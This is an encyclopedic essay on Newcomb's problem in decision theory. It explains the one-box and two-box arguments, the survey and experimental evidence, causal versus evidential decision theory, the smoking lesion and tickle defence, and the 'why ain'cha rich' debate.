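# Newcomb's Problem and the Regret of Rationality

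## Newcomb's problem and how people answer it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A being with an excellent record of predicting human choices offers someone two boxes, and the contents of one box depend on what the being predicted that person would do. Two principles of good choice that usually agree lead to opposite choices here. People who follow one principle can expect about a million dollars, while those who follow the other can expect about a thousand. Many philosophers nonetheless think the poorer group chose correctly, which raises the question of whether a rational person could have grounds to regret being rational.

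### The two boxes

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside.

Some time earlier, the forecasting being, called the Predictor here and Omega in some writings, studied the chooser and made a forecast. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left that box empty if it expected the chooser to two-box or to decide at random, say by tossing a coin. The chooser starts deliberating only after this, and nothing that happens from then on changes the contents. The chooser knows these rules and how good the Predictor's record is, but not what it forecast.

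| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The $1,001,000 and the $0 each require a mistake by the Predictor, so few choosers ever see either.

### How the puzzle spread

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it from a mutual friend, Martin Kruskal of Princeton, at a party Nozick later called the most consequential he had attended, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick worked on the problem in his dissertation and later published the first discussion of it. That paper, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), asks the reader to imagine having enormous confidence in the being's predictions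 but gives no figure for its accuracy.

Martin Gardner then introduced the puzzle to a mass audience in his July 1973 *Scientific American* column. He received so many letters that he gave the March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick, who had read more than 650 pages of them. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Five recommended some form of cheating, 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that no such Predictor could exist. Wolpert and Benford (2010) recall in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that Newcomb himself would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being. Gregory Benford had worked with Newcomb.

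### The case for one box and the case for two

Stating the clash exactly takes a few terms from decision theory. An *act* is an option open to the chooser. A *state* is a way the world might be that affects how the acts turn out. In the table above, the acts are the rows and the states are the columns. The *probability* of a state is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident the chooser should be that the state is the actual one. A *conditional probability* measures how likely one thing is given another, such as the chance that the street is wet given that it rained overnight. To find the *expected value* of an act, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so a ticket with a one in ten chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $10. One act *dominates* another if it turns out better in every state. According to the principle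 of dominance, the chooser should take such an act, and applying the principle doesn't require knowing any probabilities.

The argument for one-boxing rests on expected value. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, suppose that the Predictor is right nine times in ten. Taking only the opaque box then has an expected value of $900,000, because it yields the million nine times in ten. Taking both boxes has an expected value of $101,000, because it yields $1,000 nine times in ten and $1,001,000 otherwise. Many of Gardner's correspondents calculated that the Predictor need only be more than 50.05 per cent accurate for one-boxing to have the higher expected value.

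The argument for two-boxing rests on dominance. The million is already in the opaque box or it is not, and the chooser cannot change that. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way. Nozick illustrated this by imagining that the far side of the opaque box is glass and that someone has been looking through it for a week. Whether or not that onlooker sees the million, they know the chooser will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

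One-boxers reply that dominance reasoning is not always safe. A student who reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she would rather not have spent the week revising, is mistaken, because revising changes her chance of passing. Many of the letters made this argument. They added that anyone can redraw the table so that the dominance disappears. If the two states are "the Predictor is right" and "the Predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, so neither act is better in both states.

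Nozick had considered this answer in his 1969 paper and rejected it. He imagined a man who knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for that disease also produces a taste for scholarship. T did not carry the gene. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because choosing scholarship would be a sign that S was his father. The choice is evidence about who his father was, but it cannot change who his father was. So for Nozick, the student should distrust dominance because revising *influences* whether she passes, and a statistical link alone would not be enough.

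He did not think the parallel settled the matter. He warned that whatever makes one case harder than another may also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who offers a parallel has to explain why the harder case looks harder. Philosophers later built the two lines of thought into general theories. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the value of an act depends on what it indicates, which favours taking one box. In causal decision theory (CDT), it depends only on what the act causes, which favours taking both.

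### What the puzzle has to rule out

Small changes to the story can make one answer right for reasons unrelated to the clash of principles. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) lists thirteen conditions that rule out such changes. Other writers usually leave several of these conditions unstated.

The Predictor must finish its forecast and fill the box before the chooser begins to deliberate, and the chooser must then have plenty of time to think. If the forecast were still open, deciding to take one box could help cause the million to appear, and two-boxers would not object to one-boxing. Some of Gardner's correspondents saw this and said they would try hard to settle on one box while the Predictor was still watching. A few hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the Predictor.

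The Predictor's accuracy must also be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose that 99 people in every 100 take both boxes, and that the Predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 99 per cent of the time, yet the opaque box is always empty and one-boxers always leave with nothing. Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that a high overall success rate does not fix how likely the Predictor is to be right about a one-boxer, which the expected-value argument requires. Neal stipulates this probability. Choosers must also have no reason to think the Predictor is better or worse at predicting them in particular, based on anything they know about themselves, such as a memory of having hated a decision theory course.

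Each person plays only once, so nobody takes one box to build a reputation for the next round. Only money counts, and each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. (If it is not, adjusting the sums restores the puzzle.) The condition that only money counts rules out Isaac Asimov's answer. He wrote to Gardner that he would take both boxes without hesitation, as a gesture of free will against a God who claimed to foresee his actions, and would willingly give up the million for it. Someone who values the gesture at more than a million dollars has an easy choice, but his payoffs differ from those in Newcomb's problem.

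### Is the problem well posed?

Some of the first readers to write in about the problem doubted that the story makes sense. Some thought that a being would have to gather information faster than light to foresee every light signal that might reach a chooser's eyes. Others held that a choice is not free if someone can predict it. Nozick's formulation weakens both objections because it only requires predictions that are almost certainly right.

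J. L. Mackie gave the doubt a more careful form in 1977. He went through the ways a Predictor might have earned its record. If a hidden trapdoor removes the million when someone reaches for both boxes, or if choices act backward in time, the choice affects the contents and one-boxing is plainly right. If the chooser's character rigidly settles the choice, advice is pointless. Mackie concluded that no conceivable situation fits everything people naturally read into the story. Neal replies that choosers need only be free in the everyday sense that they can reconsider and may reach a different decision. Mackie himself softened his position for cases in which character only inclines a person one way. The two arguments conflict at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent, so a fallible Predictor of this sort still poses the puzzle. Mackie's doubt keeps more of its force against a Predictor that almost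 never errs, for which the method of prediction starts to matter.

Wolpert and Benford argue that the story combines two different games, and that each answer is correct for one of them. In the game where one-boxing is correct, the chooser sets the probability of each choice, and the Predictor sets the probability of each forecast *given* the choice. In the game where two-boxing is correct, the Predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and the chooser picks independently of it. Nobody can play both games at once, because if a person chooses independently of the forecast and takes both boxes three times in four, no Predictor can match that person every time. They argue that the paradox disappears once someone specifies which game is being played.

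Neal objects that a game in which forecast and choice are independent leaves out the Predictor's skill, which is the whole point of the story. The objection seems right, because two-boxers do not assume independence. As Gardner noted in his column, people who defend the dominance argument expect to find the opaque box empty. They agree that the forecast is correlated with the choice, but deny that this gives them a reason to leave $1,000 behind when their choice does not cause the forecast. Specifying every probability in the story would not change their minds.

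### How people choose

Nozick observed in 1969 that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over which answer is right. Professional philosophers are still split, though they lean towards two boxes. In the first of David Bourget and David Chalmers's two surveys, in 2009, 31.4 per cent of 931 philosophy faculty accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 21.3 per cent towards one. The remaining 47.4 per cent included those who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. The 217 philosophy undergraduates who took part that year divided almost equally, 40 for one box and 35 for two.

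*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes the second survey, which asked around 2,000 philosophers 100 questions in 2020. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that 1,071 people gave a view on Newcomb's problem, and another 714 skipped it or said they weren't familiar enough with it. A blog post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks the answers down by specialty and separates the departments most like those of 2009.

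| Group in the 2020 survey | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| All decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Philosophers, 2009-like departments | 470 | 28% | 43% |
| Decision theorists, 2009-like departments | 22 | 23% | 73% |
| Greek and Roman specialists, 2009-like departments | 17 | 41% | 29% |

In both surveys, roughly three philosophers chose two boxes for every two who chose one, among comparable departments. Specialists in decision theory favour two boxes much more heavily. The post, whose writer thinks they are badly wrong, reports that they had moved further towards two boxes since 2009, though the samples were only 31 and 22. The figures are consistent with specialists two-boxing because they have studied the arguments, but also with the field attracting people who already found dominance compelling.

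*A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, for which Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein gathered all the polls they could find, reports that groups outside philosophy usually favour one box, by about as much as philosophers favour two. Controlled experiments are few and small. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larsson found that 17 of 19 participants would take one box, but some of them may have thought that their choice affected the earlier forecast. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to rule out that idea in 1992 by making the Predictor a computer program that worked from an existing database, but 65 per cent of their 40 participants still took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical" thinking, in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without really believing that they can.

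More recent work casts doubt on how firm that majority is. In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, Greene, Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024) recast the problem as a game show without boxes. A host offers the contestant $1,000. A machine that has made two million correct predictions has already paid $1,000,000 into the contestant's bank account if it predicted that the contestant would refuse the offer. In the first study, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, which is equivalent to one-boxing. In the second, 61 of 92 took it.

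The second version differed in three ways. It added a sentence explaining that the machine collected its information before the show, it asked participants to work out the payoffs when the machine was wrong as well as when it was right, and it recruited them from a different website. Greene and colleagues suspect that the extra questions had most of the effect, since Shafir and Tversky had included a similar explanation and still found a one-boxing majority. They think people who hear of a near-perfect correlation tacitly treat it as a causal link, and that thinking about the machine's errors stops them from doing so. That is plausible, but the three changes were made together, so the experiments cannot separate their effects. Each study also excluded about 71 per cent of its recruits, many of them for failing comprehension or attention checks. And questions about the machine's rare mistakes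 might push people towards two-boxing, just as questions about its successes might push them towards one-boxing.

The same participants also said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made if they woke the next morning with no memory of it. Philosophers who defend two-boxing commonly say they would take the $1,000 but be delighted to learn they had refused it, since that would mean they were almost certainly rich. Most ordinary two-boxers did not share this preference. In the second study, 56 of the 61 preferred to learn they had taken the $1,000.

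## Causal and evidential decision theory

In the 1970s and early 1980s, philosophers worked out how to state the one-boxer's and two-boxer's arguments as expected value calculations that differ only in which probabilities they use. A one-boxer weights each outcome by how likely it is *given* the act, while a two-boxer weights it by how likely the act *would be to lead to* it. These probabilities are the same for most everyday choices but very different in Newcomb's problem.

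### Two formulas

Richard Jeffrey gave evidential decision theory its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Let A be an act, let S1, S2 and so on be the possible states of the world, and let D(A, S) measure how much the chooser wants the outcome of doing A in state S. The evidential value of A is then

V(A) = P(S1 | A) × D(A, S1) + P(S2 | A) × D(A, S2) + …

Here P(S1 | A) is the conditional probability of S1 given A. V(A) measures how welcome it would be to learn that one was going to do A, so philosophers often call it the act's *news value*. EDT is the rule of choosing the act with the highest V.

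This formula does not distinguish between an act that causes a state and one that merely tends to accompany it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though one toss has no influence on the other. The distinction doesn't matter for the student deciding whether to revise, because revising is a sign that she will pass and also helps her to pass, but it does matter when an act is only a sign of the outcome.

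Robert Stalnaker suggested a remedy in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the thought that a person weighing a decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. The answers are *counterfactuals*, statements of the form "if I were to do A, then S would be true", which philosophers write as A □→ S. Putting their probabilities in place of the conditional ones gives the causal value of an act:

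U(A) = P(A □→ S1) × D(A, S1) + P(A □→ S2) × D(A, S2) + …

The answer then depends on how one reads the counterfactuals. Causal theorists hold the past fixed, as nearly as possible, and ask what would follow from each act. This excludes reasoning backward from the act to a different past, as people naturally do when they say, "If I were to take one box, the Predictor would have foreseen it." On the causal reading, "if I were to take one box, the million would be there" is true only if the million is there already.

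This version of the theory has trouble with chance events. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps nothing settles how the coin would land if someone took the bet. Then it is false that the buyer would lose $99 and also false that she would lose $100. Both counterfactuals get a probability of zero, so the bet has a value of zero, and the formula permits buying it even though the buyer is certain to lose at least $99.

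Lewis avoided this in *Causal decision theory* (1981) by building the causal information into the states. A *dependency hypothesis*, K, is a complete account of how the things a person cares about depend, or fail to depend, on what she does now. It can mention chances, such as a one in two chance of heads if she takes the bet. Since she has no influence over which dependency hypothesis is true, she weights each one by its plain, unconditional probability:

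U(A) = P(K1) × D(A, K1) + P(K2) × D(A, K2) + …

where D(A, K1) is now the value she should expect from doing A if K1 is true.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same contrast in statisticians' notation, identifying EDT with maximising E(U | A = a), the average payoff among people who in fact do *a*. CDT maximises E(U | do(a)), the average payoff if an outside intervention made everyone do *a*. To calculate the second quantity, one writes an equation for each variable showing what determines it, then replaces the equation for the act with A = a and leaves the other equations alone. In Newcomb's problem the equation for the forecast doesn't include the act, so intervening on the act doesn't change the forecast.

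The causal formulas can give different results in unusual cases. Gallow proves that the main ones give the same result when there is a fact about what each act would lead to, as there is in Newcomb's problem.

### The calculation at 90 per cent

Suppose again that the Predictor is right nine times in ten about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Evidential decision theory then gives the values that Schmidtz and Wright calculated, $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking two.

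For the causal values, let *q* be the chooser's *credence*, or degree of belief, that the opaque box is full. The same *q* goes into both lines, because neither act would change the contents:

U(one box) = *q* × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever *q* is.

| Credence that the box is full | Causal value of one box | Causal value of two boxes |
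|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |

The 10 per cent row shows how the theories differ. Someone who is sure she will take both boxes should think there is a one in ten chance that the million is there. She values two-boxing at $101,000 under either theory, but the theories disagree about the value of one-boxing, which she is not going to do. Under EDT, it is worth $900,000, since that is what one-boxers can expect on average. Under CDT, it is worth $100,000, because taking only the opaque box would not change what is already in it, and she would go without the $1,000.

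Some of Gardner's correspondents redrew the table around whether the Predictor is right, which removes dominance from the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this doesn't change CDT's recommendation. If the Predictor forecast one-boxing, it would be right if the agent took one box and wrong if she took both. So the probability that it would be right if she took one box and the probability that it would be wrong if she took both are each *q*, the probability that it forecast one-boxing. With these probabilities in CDT's formula, two-boxing is still $1,000 ahead.

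### How accurate the Predictor has to be

The point at which EDT switches from two boxes to one follows from a short derivation. Call the small prize *x* and the large prize *z*. The chooser gets *z* if the Predictor forecast one-boxing, plus *x* if she takes both boxes, so

V(one box) − V(two boxes) = *z* × [P(full | one box) − P(full | two boxes)] − *x*

This is positive when the difference in square brackets is greater than *x*/*z*, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. EDT therefore favours one-boxing whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than this ratio. With the usual sums the ratio is 0.001.

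If the Predictor is right with probability *r* about everyone, the difference is *r* − (1 − *r*), or 2*r* − 1. It exceeds 0.001 when *r* exceeds 0.5005, or 50.05 per cent, the threshold that Gardner's readers calculated. At 90 per cent accuracy the difference is 0.8, so an evidential chooser would leave the transparent box behind as long as it held less than $800,000.

CDT has the same threshold, except that the act must *cause* the difference in brackets. In the standard story that difference is zero, so no prize is large enough to make one-boxing worthwhile. But suppose the chooser suspects that the million is in the box and that a trapdoor, like the one Mackie imagined, will remove it if she reaches for both boxes. If her credence in this is above one in a thousand, CDT favours one-boxing too. Two-boxing on causal grounds therefore requires extreme confidence that the choice does not affect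 the contents.

### The smoking lesion

Because opinion on Newcomb's problem is so divided, critics of EDT looked for cases with the same structure and a more obvious answer. The best known is the smoking lesion. A person believes that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and that the two go together because a certain gene causes each of them separately. She must decide whether to smoke. She would slightly prefer to, but she very much wants to avoid cancer.

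Suppose that the pleasure of smoking is worth 1, that cancer is worth −100, and that 20 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of non-smokers get cancer. If she takes these frequencies as her own conditional probabilities, the evidential value of smoking is 1 − 20 = −19 and that of abstaining is −2, so EDT appears to favour abstaining. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1, because she already either has the gene or lacks it. Smoking corresponds to taking the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's Problem, and freedom from cancer corresponds to the million.

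Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, reports that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong advice here. Giving up a pleasure would only spare her unwelcome evidence, without protecting her from the gene. Lewis accused evidential theorists of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Sjölander describes the case as a standard example of *confounding*, in which a common cause produces an association that a careless observer mistakes for a causal effect. Smokers are worse off on average because more of them carry the gene. A doctor who inferred that quitting would help would be wrong, and EDT seems to build the same error into a decision rule.

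Evidential theorists can answer that they recommend acting on conditional probabilities and never mistook the association for a causal effect. The relevant probabilities are those of a particular person who knows a good deal about herself, and they need not match the frequencies in the population.

### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells developed this answer in the early 1980s. It starts with a question about mechanism: how does the gene get people to smoke? The likeliest way is by giving them a craving, and a person can usually tell whether she has a craving. If she has one, she should already suspect that she carries the gene, and if she has none, she should already be relieved. Either way the bad or good news reaches her before she decides, and lighting a cigarette adds nothing to it. In symbols,

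P(cancer | craving and smoking) = P(cancer | craving and not smoking)

The craving *screens off* smoking from cancer, meaning that once she takes the craving into account, smoking is no longer evidence of cancer. Suppose she feels it and puts her risk at 30 per cent. Smoking then has an evidential value of 1 − 30 = −29 and abstaining has −30, so EDT favours smoking after all. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, where a "tickle" is any inner sign that reveals the hidden cause.

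Sjölander's equations give the defence some support. In his version of the case, the gene affects neither a person's beliefs about the world nor the decision theory she follows. Those two things fully determine what a follower of EDT or CDT does, so the gene can influence smoking only among people who follow neither theory. Someone who chooses by calculating expected values therefore has little reason to apply those people's statistics to herself.

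Some hidden causes produce no craving that a person can feel, so Eells offered a more general argument. He assumed that any such cause can lead a *rational* person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she already knows what she believes and wants, her choice gives her no further information about the cause. Eells called this knowledge of her own beliefs and desires a *metatickle*.

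The general argument also applies to Newcomb's problem. The Predictor must have detected something about the chooser that must affect her choice through her beliefs and desires. If she knows those beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. P(full | one box) then equals P(full | two boxes), so EDT favours two boxes. Eells welcomed this result because it meant that a theory without causal notions could give the same answers as causal decision theory. For an evidential theorist who thinks one-boxing is correct, the argument is useful in other cases but gives the wrong answer here.

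Such a theorist needs the defence to work in the gene case and fail in the Predictor case. Schwarz reports that Arif Ahmed, the best-known recent defender of EDT, endorses the tickle defence and rejects most supposed real-life versions of Newcomb's problem, but makes an exception for some forms of the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two separated people does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. If they think alike, one person's cooperation is strong evidence of the other's, and no craving or other inner sign provides that evidence beforehand. EDT favours cooperating and CDT favours refusing, and neither is obviously mistaken.

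### Replies to the defence

Bas van Fraassen questioned the assumption that the gene works through the craving. It might instead make people who intend to smoke more likely to carry out the intention. Smoking would then still be some evidence of the gene, even for someone who knew her own desires. Ahmed replies that the person in this story chooses only whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no sign of the gene. Schwarz, though critical of the defence overall, accepts this reply.

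The assumption of self-knowledge is harder to defend. Lewis agreed that no Newcomb problem can arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes knowing one's own mind. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who can't tell exactly how strong their desires are until they act. Schwarz goes further and denies that rationality requires this knowledge. A rational person has to choose the best act given her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do so reliably without being able to report what they are.

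Ahmed suggests that someone who doesn't know about her desire to smoke would discover it while deliberating, as she came to favour smoking. Schwarz replies that this discovery comes too late, because she is certain that she will smoke only once she has decided, and until then smoking would still be bad news.

He also builds a version of the case to get around the defence. A person believes that the gene causes cancer and, separately, gives its carriers a desire to smoke so overwhelming that they would rather smoke and have cancer than do neither. She also believes that people without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. She lacks the gene and has only a slight desire to smoke, but she doesn't know either fact. Since everyone with the gene smokes, not smoking would be excellent news, so under EDT she should abstain. Under CDT she should smoke.

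Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the smoking lesion story is coherent. Strangely, it requires a heroine who can't tell a mild preference from an irresistible compulsion. People do misjudge their own motives, so the case is possible, but it is much less simple than the example that seemed to refute EDT. The smoking lesion is a serious objection to EDT only for choosers who lack this kind of self-knowledge.

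### Attempts to reconcile the theories

Eells hoped that a reflective follower of EDT would end up agreeing with CDT. Brian Skyrms tested this by modelling deliberation as a process that takes time. His chooser begins with some probability of taking both boxes and shifts it towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. As she becomes surer of what she will do, she learns about herself, so the difference between P(full | one box) and P(full | two boxes) shrinks, reaching zero when she is certain of either act.

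Suppose she starts out undecided. The difference is large, so one-boxing has the higher value and she leans towards it. As she leans further, the difference shrinks. When it reaches 0.001, the threshold derived above, the two acts have equal value and she stops, almost certain that she will take one box. If she had started out nearly sure that she would take both boxes, the difference would already have been below the threshold and she would have settled on two-boxing. Where she ends up therefore depends on where she starts, whereas CDT rules out one-boxing from every starting point.

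Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Skyrms's chooser stops deliberating too soon. When the two values are equal, her choice is still evidence about the box, so she could still learn from further reflection. Huttegger therefore lets the two conditional probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation, however sure she is of what she will do. She may lean towards taking one box for a while, but the difference between the probabilities eventually drops below the threshold, two-boxing comes to have the higher value, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

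The model assumes that reflection uncovers everything her choice could reveal. Huttegger grants that this assumption can fail, for instance if she believes the Predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. He says that such a person doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", because she believes something other than her beliefs, desires and standards of choice is influencing her. He thinks the theories conflict only in this uncomfortable situation.

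That concession covers many cases, because a chooser ends up with two boxes on evidential grounds only if the difference falls below 0.001. Among people who know as much about themselves as she does, the Predictor can then be right no more than about 50.05 per cent of the time. In the usual story, self-knowledge does not bring the Predictor's accuracy so close to chance, and Neal's condition about self-knowledge rules this out. Huttegger shows how a thoughtful evidential chooser could come to take two boxes in some problems of this kind, but does not resolve the conflict in the standard one.

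Boris Kment tries to combine the theories instead. His paper *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* begins with a bet that Ahmed devised as an objection to CDT. A person is certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or leave it down, and each act counts as a bet on the claim that the past and the laws guarantee she will leave it down.

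| | Past and laws guarantee arm down | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Leave arm down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Raising her arm is $9 better in each column, and she has no influence over the past or the laws, so standard CDT favours raising it. But she knows that if she raises it, the claim is false and she loses $1, and if she leaves it down, the claim is true and she wins $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should leave it down. He thinks CDT goes wrong by giving weight to possibilities she knows to be impossible, such as winning $10 by raising her arm when the past guarantees that she won't raise it.

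His remedy is to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the chooser cannot affect. She should therefore use EDT to the extent that she thinks those facts settle what she does, and CDT to the extent that she thinks they leave it open. The value of an act is the average of its EDT and CDT values, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. In Newcomb's problem, she should take one box if she is certain that her choice is already settled, and both if she is certain that it is open.

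Between those extremes the answer depends on the numbers, which heavily favour one-boxing. For a chooser who is equally inclined to either act and expects 90 per cent accuracy whether or not the past settles her choice, one-boxing is $799,000 better than two-boxing under EDT and only $1,000 worse under CDT. Even a small weight on the evidential answer is therefore decisive. By Kment's formula, one-boxing is right if her credence that her choice is already settled is as low as about one in 400. Most people have at least that much doubt about free will, so under the compromise most of them should take one box.

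A two-boxer will find that hard to accept. The $1,000 is available whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic, and a faint suspicion about physics is an odd reason to leave it. Kment recognises that his theory conflicts with the usual principle of dominance, and he argues for restricting the principle. The arm-raising bet gives some independent reason to do so, since following dominance there means choosing a certain loss over a certain gain. But a person can reject dominance for a bet on her own inability to act and still apply it to a box whose contents are compatible with either choice.

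### What an act is for

The formulas of causal and evidential decision theory reflect a disagreement about the purpose of choosing. Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, asks whether rational choice aims at good effects or at good news. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, recommends that people think about what their decisions reveal instead of what they cause.

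"Good effects" is an imprecise description of what a causal theorist wants from an act, which is for things to go better than they would have gone without it. In an example of Kment's, pressing a button before eight o'clock will cause the world to improve overnight. If nobody presses it, Mary will certainly press her own button later, with the same result. Pressing the first button would cause the improvement, but someone who cares only that the world improves has no reason to press it. The counterfactual formula gives the right answer, because the world would be equally good either way.

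An evidential theorist wants the money as much as anyone does, so the phrase "good news" can also mislead by making EDT sound like a taste for pleasant surprises. She has to decide before she knows what is in the box, and she judges each act by what she could reasonably expect if she learned that she was doing it. If taking one box gives her excellent grounds to expect a million dollars, and taking both gives her excellent grounds to expect a thousand, she thinks that settles which to prefer.

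A causal theorist also asks whether the act would help bring about the million. She can accept all of the evidential theorist's probabilities, including the high probability that the opaque box is empty if she takes both, and still take both. She expects to leave with $1,000 while the one-boxers leave with a million, but she denies that she could have had the million by choosing as they did.

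## The argument that one-boxers end up richer

One-boxers often ask causal theorists, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this challenge the best-known argument for EDT. Only money counts in Newcomb's problem, so a theory of rational choice looks bad if its followers reliably get less of it. Causal theorists usually answer that two-boxers are poorer because the Predictor offered them less, and that they made the best choice available to them.

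### From average wealth to rational choice

Ahmed and Price set out the argument in steps:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

One-boxers argue that it is rational to take one box because people who do so do better than people who take both. Causal theorists accept that premise, which follows from the description of the Predictor, but object that "does better" is ambiguous. One-boxers as a group do better than two-boxers as a group. It is a further claim that a particular person would do better by taking one box, and causal theorists think she would do $1,000 worse. Weatherson (2024) raises a different objection in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*. In some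 problems, followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) foreseeably end up poorer than followers of some causal theories, so an evidential theorist who relied on this argument would have to give up EDT as well.

Some one-boxers argue instead that a rational person maximises expected return, which is far higher for one-boxing. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that this begs the question. An act's expected return is its evidential value, so the premise that rational people maximise expected return is equivalent to EDT.

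Imagining many rounds of the game doesn't remove the assumption. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the debate as a conversation between Erica, who took one box on a game show, and Chloe, who took both. Erica argues that a single result might be luck, but that over many rounds a person's average return almost certainly comes close to the expected return. She is right about the mathematics, but the average depends on how often the box is full in these imaginary rounds. The machine on the show is right nine times in ten, so Erica assumes that the box is full nine times in ten for her and one time in ten for Chloe. If it were full equally often for both of them, Chloe would average $1,000 more. Each theory has a long run in which its followers are richer, and Erica and Chloe disagree about which long run is relevant.

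Wells thinks one-boxers should present the argument as an *inference to the best explanation*, which starts from an agreed fact and accepts the hypothesis that best explains it. Suppose Eva follows EDT and Casey follows CDT, and each faces Newcomb's problem once a month. Each forgets every round before the next, so she always believes she is making a one-off choice. Eva nearly always gets $1,000,000 and Casey nearly always gets $1,000. According to one-boxers, the best explanation of this gap is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not. This version doesn't assume that EDT is correct, so a causal theorist has to offer a better explanation.

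### The shocked professor

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short comic play, dramatises the appeal of the argument. Professor Causey is showing a potential donor around a building where the electrical outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that a person will touch it, it shocks her either way, slightly worse if she doesn't. If it predicts that she won't touch it, it never shocks her, and it plays a pleasant melody if she does touch it, though the scanners are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet has made, so Causey keeps putting his finger in the outlets and getting shocked, while children and first-year students walk past unharmed.

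The donor then meets Professor Evidentia, who takes out a stun gun and prepares to shock the donor for her own good. Last week, a device in the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would fire. It gave the donor 20 equally painful shocks then if it predicted that Evidentia wouldn't, and none if it predicted that she would. Evidentia doesn't know which happened. If she fires, the donor has almost certainly suffered only one shock in total, so EDT favours firing, although the only effect will be more pain.

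The donor thinks both professors are mad. Yet they face the same kind of problem with different story details, and anyone who thinks Causey should leave the outlets alone should also think Evidentia should fire. Elga suspects that these details distort people's reactions to at least one of the two cases. For instance, a reader may half believe that Causey's outlets are ordinary, and if Causey took that possibility seriously enough, CDT would also favour leaving them alone. The feeling that Causey must be irrational because he keeps getting shocked is therefore weak evidence against his theory.

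### Paying people before they choose

Gibbard and Harper drew a different moral from the one-boxers' wealth. If a being is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards people whom it expects to be irrational, then irrational people will be rich. Lewis endorsed this reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), but wrote that the Predictor *pre-rewards* irrationality, because "reward" might suggest that the irrational choice brings about the payment. The Predictor pays in advance, based on its forecast. When two-boxers came to choose, "there were no millions to be had", so they took $1,000 rather than nothing.

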